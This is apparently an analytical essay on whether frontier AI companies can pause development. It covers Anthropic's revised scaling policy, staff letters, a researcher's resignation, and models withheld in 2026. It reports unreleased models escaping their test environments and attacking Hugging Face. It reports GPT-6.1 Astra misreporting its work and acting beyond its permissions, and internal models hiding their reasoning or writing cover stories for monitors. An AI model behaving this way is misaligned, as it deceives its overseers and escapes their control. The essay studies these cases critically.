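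Every company can make this argument at the same time. A company knows its own precautions in detail and sees little of anyone else's, so several companies can each sincerely believe that they are the careful one. Suppose five companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is about 23 percent. If one company leaves, it falls only to about 19 percent, so each can truthfully say that its leaving would make little difference. If all five left, the risk would be zero. Each company takes it as given that the other four will stay, although they may be staying for the same reason.

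### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help somebody make a dangerous weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Firstpost quotes the commitment, which was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

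The policy called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what such capable models would need. In May 2025 it activated the level 3 safeguards, which include software that screens users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It says the policy pushed it to develop these filters and their cost was reasonable. The pledge had therefore improved the company's safeguards without stopping its progress.

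Anthropic had also adjusted the policy in October 2024. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that version kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But a model that could copy itself and survive without human help no longer automatically required the level 3 safeguards. Instead, it called for more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind didn't justify the stricter level. That may well have been correct, but a company that tests its own models and can also change the thresholds has a lot of freedom.

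The pledge was conditional from the start. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A published roadmap sets further safety goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

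A promise to delay survives in an appendix about competitors, which sets out three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It is clearly in the lead | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at the frontier has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up with them |
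| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

None of the three covers a close race against a company whose safeguards are weak or unknown, which is the situation Anthropic was founded to deal with. In such a race, Anthropic may go ahead based on a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' systems pose anyway. This procedure formalizes the reasoning of the five companies above, but it comes with conditions. Anthropic must publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, describe what it has done to warn the public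 and encourage regulation, and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who choose some of its directors. It must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The first is that its tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The second is that governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third is that a single company may be unable to meet the highest standards. Anthropic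 cites a RAND report that found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Uncertainty about thresholds is a good reason to rewrite them, but it doesn't do much to justify dropping the pledge, since Anthropic had already been applying safeguards whenever it was unsure. The third reason matters more. If nobody can meet a standard, a company that has promised to meet it or pause will have to pause, perhaps for years, while others continue. Anthropic argues in the new policy that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" in that case, and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It concedes that this had not yet happened. The company also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had influenced the decision, according to Firstpost.

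Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments and will instead decide for itself whether the benefits of a release exceed the risks. He regrets the change, but adds that "officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later". This seems fair. If Anthropic was going to abandon the pledge under pressure, anyone relying on it was better off knowing early.

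The loss is still considerable. A pause pledge is most useful when a rival is close, because that is when a company most wants to cut corners. The new promise to delay applies when Anthropic is far ahead or when all its rivals are careful, and in either case it loses relatively little by delaying. On the day the new version took effect, Anthropic was also resisting Pete Hegseth's demand that it drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It risked a large part of its revenue to keep those limits on how a customer could use its models, but gave up a general promise about how fast it would build them. There is no evidence that the two decisions were connected.

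Anthropic published three further versions by the end of May 2026, so even the weaker text had changed three times in about three months.

### The staff letter

By summer, the same companies were asking for help to slow down. In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development down or halt it for a while. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Days later, on 28 July, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published an open letter. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures at its launch, and more soon followed.

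*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

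Google's staff had protested against their managers over Project Maven, but many managers signed this letter, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Their signatures made the letter harder to dismiss and show that the people who run the research were uneasy too. But the letter is addressed to Washington and contains no demands of the employers, and staff who sign a letter alongside their chief executive are not putting much pressure on him.

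The employees' open letter doesn't ask for a slowdown either. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi points out that the signatories want to prepare mechanisms that governments and companies could use later, so people could sign without believing that the time for a slowdown had come. This probably explains much of the support. The companies could welcome the letter without giving up much. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI's reply that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

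John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, went further in his comment, hoping that the companies would begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Rivals who agree to limit production usually do so to raise prices, and a court might not make an exception for companies that did so because they feared their product.

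### Coxon resigns

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune reports that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. He had joined Anthropic earlier that year partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress's *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

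According to the summary in Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that researchers at both companies can see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He thought a private company had no right to take that gamble for everyone. He did not accuse Anthropic of faking its safety work. He did say that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

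Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent, and said the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. His figure is a personal estimate, not the result of an established method. Still, it is remarkable that he could say this and keep his job, and that it didn't embarrass Anthropic into stopping anything. Anthropic's policy forbids contracts that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, which makes such candour easier.

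It is hard to know how much difference one resignation makes. Coxon acknowledged that his leaving would not by itself slow the race, and Anthropic can hire another researcher. But Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon was hopeful about agreements between American companies, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made more achievable, but he doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race.

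### Amodei's essay and the replies

Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published his own call to slow down. He had once thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from models as weak as those of 2023. He changed his mind because AI was now helping to build its successors and progress had sped up sharply since about the start of the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

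His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

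Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He is therefore offering to slow down if his competitors do too. The new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy makes roughly the same offer.

Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he also saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but did not propose a policy. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of companies control AI. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary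 and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models.

Trump rejected the plan. The companies need his government to relax the antitrust rules and negotiate with China for the second and third steps, so his refusal blocked most of it. China also responded negatively. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to exclude China from the global governance of AI.

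### What the companies bound themselves to do

For all the talk of pacing, the only firm commitment in this exchange was to let evaluators in. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised in it to train its next model any later than planned if the other went ahead. (OpenAI did pause some training that summer after its own incidents.)

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the evaluators will achieve much. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks tolerate supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees working alongside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs there. If the industry's funders match those salaries, the evaluators will depend on the people they are judging. He expects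 something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose Enron's fraud.

This is a serious weakness, though evaluators who can't stop a project may still be able to report on it. METR published its own investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei relied on it in his essay. Anthropic already bars the outside reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company. A similar rule for embedded evaluators, and a waiting period before they could take a job at Anthropic, would answer part of Karpf's objection. The company could still change these rules or end the arrangement.

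On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Trump called it "morally binding". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked for much more in June, when he argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models.

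California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic deals with such laws in separate documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a promise that its board can amend.

Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a public share sale with the American regulator when Amodei published his essay, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Karpf believes that Amodei's fears are sincere but concludes that "he is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic can reply that it needs the money from a listing to stay at the frontier, where it can influence its rivals. But investors in a company like this usually want rapid growth, and they would probably object if it held back a profitable model while OpenAI sold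 one. Anthropic already found it too hard to promise a pause in February 2026, and it would find it harder with public shareholders.

### The case for not slowing down

Some people think a slowdown is the greater danger. Their most common argument is that China would overtake the United States. Others think the warnings are exaggerated. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Trump has called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the leading AI chips, speaks of "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accepts that caution is warranted but says the companies should manage the risks themselves and that the warnings are "becoming a panic".

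Huang would lose sales in a slowdown, and Amodei might gain from rules that suit Anthropic, so we can't settle the question by looking at their interests. The argument about China depends on how long the American lead is. If it is long, as Alberto believes, American companies could use some of that time to work on safety. If it is short, a slowdown in the United States alone might give the lead to a government that Americans have good reason to distrust, and only an agreement that includes China would work.

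Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning in interviews on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. In one of them, Yann LeCun makes a case that doesn't depend on China. He argues that developers improve AI gradually and that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. He says a personal AI assistant could filter out another AI's attempts at manipulation, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. He also argues that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage.

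Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The researchers found the same pattern across the podcast's guests, who disagreed about existential risk mainly because their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect differed. Podcast guests are a narrow sample, but the finding suggests that conscience may not stop a dangerous project, because a developer who shares LeCun's forecasts would feel no reluctance, however much he values human life.

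The strongest reason for speed appears in Amodei's essay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die in each year of delay whom AI could have saved, and they can't be asked to wait for better safety research. But a disaster on the scale that Hubinger fears would kill everyone, including the patients AI might have cured. Even a small reduction in that risk could justify a year's delay, provided that the delay does reduce it.

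Musk thought research was unlikely to slow down but suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. This compromise would restrict a company less than a pause, because it could keep up with its rivals in research and use its best models itself. But it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during testing.

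## Finished models that were held back

Under Musk's compromise, companies would continue their research but withhold new capabilities from the public. OpenAI and Anthropic had already done something similar several times. The table lists five models that one of the two companies had largely finished and then delayed or cancelled, citing safety as a reason.

| Model | Stated reason | Time until release |
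|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Fake news, impersonation and spam | About nine months, in stages |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | More safety tests before an irreversible release | 25 days after the second postponement |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Skill at breaking into software | About two months, until a model of its class came out |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Possibly critical hacking ability | About four weeks |
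| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Unauthorised actions and inaccurate reports of its work | Cancelled; a successor came out 50 days later |

OpenAI waited longest in 2019, when it had almost nothing to sell and no rival was selling anything similar. None of the later delays lasted much more than two months. This pattern is consistent with growing competitive pressure, but five cases are too few to establish it, and companies may have shelved other models without telling anyone.

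### Four earlier delays

GPT-2 was a program that could continue almost any text a user typed in. In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version and held back the full one because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce convincing lies. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had already published their own version. According to The Decoder, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good because others could easily repeat the work, though it might set a useful precedent. Developers mostly learned from it to test and secure models before releasing them, and seldom to withhold them.

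OpenAI had planned to release an open-weight model in July 2025, but postponed it for the second time in about a month. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, so its maker can't recall it, correct it or cut off a user who abuses it. Sam Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, according to Silicon UK. Aidan Clark, who led the team, said they wanted a model they were "proud of along every axis", which suggests that quality was also a concern.

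Waiting put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had made open models popular that January and other Chinese companies had followed. OpenAI released two models, under the name gpt-oss, on 5 August. Before that, its researchers had trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, which was a sensible test because strangers would be able to retrain the released models. They judged that even this copy fell short of the company's "high" risk level.

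Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to a limited group. It wrote in its report on the model, quoted by Gizmodo, that a "large increase in capabilities" had led it not to make the model generally available. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous abilities, said that Mythos could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" that the best human specialists would struggle to find, and write the code to exploit them (Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026)). RTÉ's *Fail Safe* adds that Mythos had found thousands within weeks, across several major operating systems.

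Gizmodo also mentions the suspicion that AI companies talk up a model's dangers to show how capable it is. A company can sincerely refuse to sell a model and still get good publicity from refusing. Graham's claims were at least fairly specific, and other companies can check whether a reported flaw in their software is real.

Holding the model back probably put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than it might have, because its closest rival planned something similar. Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising a comparable model that it would also give only to a small set of companies. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. By then, the organisations with early access had had about two months to look for flaws.

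In August OpenAI slowed the release of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. At the start of September it concluded that the model had reached that level, but released it anyway. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

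A developer can split a release in this way when the danger comes from what some users might ask for. It can block requests for help with hacking and still allow requests for help with spreadsheets. Blocking requests is much less useful when the model misbehaves during ordinary work, which is the problem OpenAI found next.

### What was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model, in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October 2026. The update was supposed to handle more complex tasks without human help. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

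The internal tests had found two main problems. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times did not accurately disclose what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. OpenAI calls staying within such limits "scope authorization".

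Suppose a user asks the model to update a company's customer records, but some are in a folder it has no permission to open. The model should stop and ask, or update the rest and say what it left out. A model that misreports its work might say it had updated everything, while one that oversteps its permissions might look for another way into the folder. A model with both problems is worse, because the user relies on its report to learn that it opened the folder without permission.

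Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal notes that the Journal did not say which ones. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether Astra misbehaved in one task out of ten or one out of ten thousand.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less prone than earlier ones to "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. Jain told CBS News that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness "even when it hits friction". This makes sense, because an agent that has learned to get past every obstacle may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle, whereas an agent that gives up at the first error message is harmless but not worth paying for.

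That may be how the problem arose, but OpenAI did not claim to know. Engadget reports that the company planned to investigate the root cause and then do more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, this time rewarding it for the correct behaviour.

### Who decided, and what it cost

OpenAI made this decision itself. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The timing was bad for business because OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, where it had often unveiled products, began the next day. Anthropic also launched its new model Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the cancellation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

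This is good evidence that reluctance can stop a release at a leading company even when a rival is close. But OpenAI was also under unusual social pressure. It had spent the summer disclosing that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. If Astra had done something alarming in a customer's account that October, OpenAI would have had to explain why it had released a model that had failed the tests.

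Customers would have disliked the faults too. A business that lets an agent handle its accounts needs to know what the agent did, just as someone who buys a household robot needs to be comfortable looking at its face. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

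The cancellation left a fairly small gap in OpenAI's range. The company launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller and more efficient model, at about the same time, and customers who needed the flagship could keep using GPT-6 Astra. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives Sol's price as $2 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $10 per million output tokens. The article's other figures imply that GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50, five times as much.

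The company also kept the base model for later versions of GPT-6. A base model is the product of the first stage of training, which is usually the most expensive. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while most other outlets say OpenAI scrapped the model. Both descriptions are fair, since OpenAI gave up one version and some weeks of sales but kept most of what it had built.

### Outside experts and the successor

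The experts the Science Media Centre consulted mostly approved of the decision but did not want such decisions to depend on the company. Fazl Barez of Oxford University called it "great news" that companies would stop a release over failed tests, and asked for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits, and said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see. Baronchelli added that tests of single agents can't always predict how a group will behave, so a tendency to ignore limits could get worse when many agents work together. He also said that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm.

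Barez raised another problem with OpenAI's plan to fix the model. Training it to do better on the tests where the problem appeared could improve its scores without removing the cause, so he wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promoted the new models mainly as better and cheaper tools for professional work. Because OpenAI had planned to release the cancelled version in October, customers got a new flagship model at most about seven weeks late.

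OpenAI rates its models for dangerous abilities. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report, says that the successor was the company's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI also rated it critical for hacking and high for biology and chemistry, and responded with more monitoring and stricter filters.

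This doesn't contradict the cancellation, which concerned a model's behaviour, not its capability. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a very capable model that stays within its limits is safer than a weaker one that doesn't. But that argument depends on accurate tests of the model's behaviour, and OpenAI had only about seven weeks to find the cause, retrain the model and test it again, though it may have begun some of that work before September.

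### Two pauses in training

OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models twice in 2026, both times after unreleased models escaped. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and shifted resources towards safety. The two-week pause applied to the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. OpenAI later said that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

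OpenAI did this without waiting for Anthropic, its main rival, to promise the same. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios found this surprising because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run, then suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra during this pause, but gave a separate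 reason for doing so.

Both pauses had ended by the time GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Before resuming training, OpenAI tightened its security and cut the models off from the internet while they trained. METR and Redwood Research, outside groups that had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, said they had not verified the company's repairs (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

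The pauses are the clearest cases in which OpenAI interrupted work on a model because it was uneasy, and they weaken the claim that a company in a race can never stop alone. But they lasted only about 25 days in total. OpenAI also ended the September pause once it had strengthened the barriers around its models, which makes an escape less likely but may do nothing to stop a model from looking for ways past its limits.

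### Unease that comes after the building

OpenAI's engineers wanted an agent that finished difficult tasks. They did not intend it to misreport its work, but deception and unauthorised actions appeared during training. These behaviours were emergent, like the declarations of love from Microsoft's Bing. Pinker's advice, "Don't build one", could not have helped, because the developers had to test the agent to learn what they had built.

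Mythos is a less clear case, since Anthropic wanted a model that was good at programming. But skill at finding mistakes in code helps both programmers who want to fix them and hackers who want to exploit them, and nobody knows exactly how much of that skill a training run will produce. Anthropic could decide what to do about Mythos's hacking ability only after measuring it.

Worried engineers have fewer arguments once a model is finished. Before a project starts, they can argue for spending the money on something else. Once the model exists, the company has already spent the money, and the obvious response to a fault is to repair it. That is usually reasonable, as with OpenAI's decision to keep its base model, but it means that a company worried about a model will tend to train it further.

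A developer also can't worry about faults it doesn't detect. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in its tests, so its makers knew something was wrong. A model better at deceiving them might have passed. Late in November, people close to both companies said this had begun to happen.

### The Axios report

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, is based on more than two dozen unnamed sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. They also said that the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

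Researchers normally check a model partly by reading the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it acts. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher told her that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". In that case, the tests that caught GPT-6.1 Astra would be least reliable for the most capable models, which most need testing.

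The report draws on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind. They agreed on the main points, though some thought the problems could be fixed and others weren't convinced. Some of the sources worked outside the companies. The report can't show how common the fear is, because the two companies employ thousands of people and worried employees have more reason to call a journalist than contented ones.

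The sources described one debate over whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only inside the companies, and another over whether to train new ones at all.

### Why keeping a model inside is not enough

Internal use appeals to a worried developer because criminals can't easily misuse a model they can't reach, and the company's researchers can keep studying it. According to Mills, companies might also sell products for business, science or mathematics that use such a model without giving customers its full capabilities.

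But withholding a model mainly protects people from what outsiders would do with it, not from what the model does during training and testing or while employees use it. Unreleased models caused some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warning that even internal testing and use carry risks. Jain acknowledged this in September when she said OpenAI was committed to making its models safe in testing as well as in users' hands.

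A company can also gain a great deal from a model that it never sells. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it but used it heavily for coding, for tasks that agents carry out on their own, and for generating data. Anthropic said that it trains many exploratory versions that it never intends to release, so Model 2 is not an example of a developer withholding a model because of qualms. It shows how a withheld model can help its developer build the next one. Two rivals could both stop releasing their best models and keep racing, while customers and the press would be less able to see their progress.

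Keeping models inside the company would also remove one source of warnings. Outsiders discovered Bing's strange conversations within days of its release. Losing such warnings is a poor reason to give everyone a system that can break into hospital computer systems, but a company that held one back would need many more outside testers than it has now to find its faults.

Stopping training would avoid these problems, since nobody can lose control of a model that doesn't exist. But a company that stopped alone would face the same objections that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. The case for stopping anyway depends mostly on whether methods of control can catch up while the models keep improving, and Mills's sources disagreed about that.

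In response to the report, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more work on security, and said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

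Anthropic's answer is better because it covers building a model as well as releasing it. Neither company denied that its employees were worried or offered to stop training. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic now also had public shareholders to satisfy. Its shares fell below their offer price for the first time that morning, before regular trading opened, although nothing shows that the Axios report caused the fall (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*).

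Some politicians tried to use the employees' unease to build outside pressure. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year. About a week after the report, Altman told a conference held by Amazon's cloud-computing business that the next generation of models would be "like the smartest thing in the universe" (TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026)). He was talking about what people would be able to build with them in 2027.
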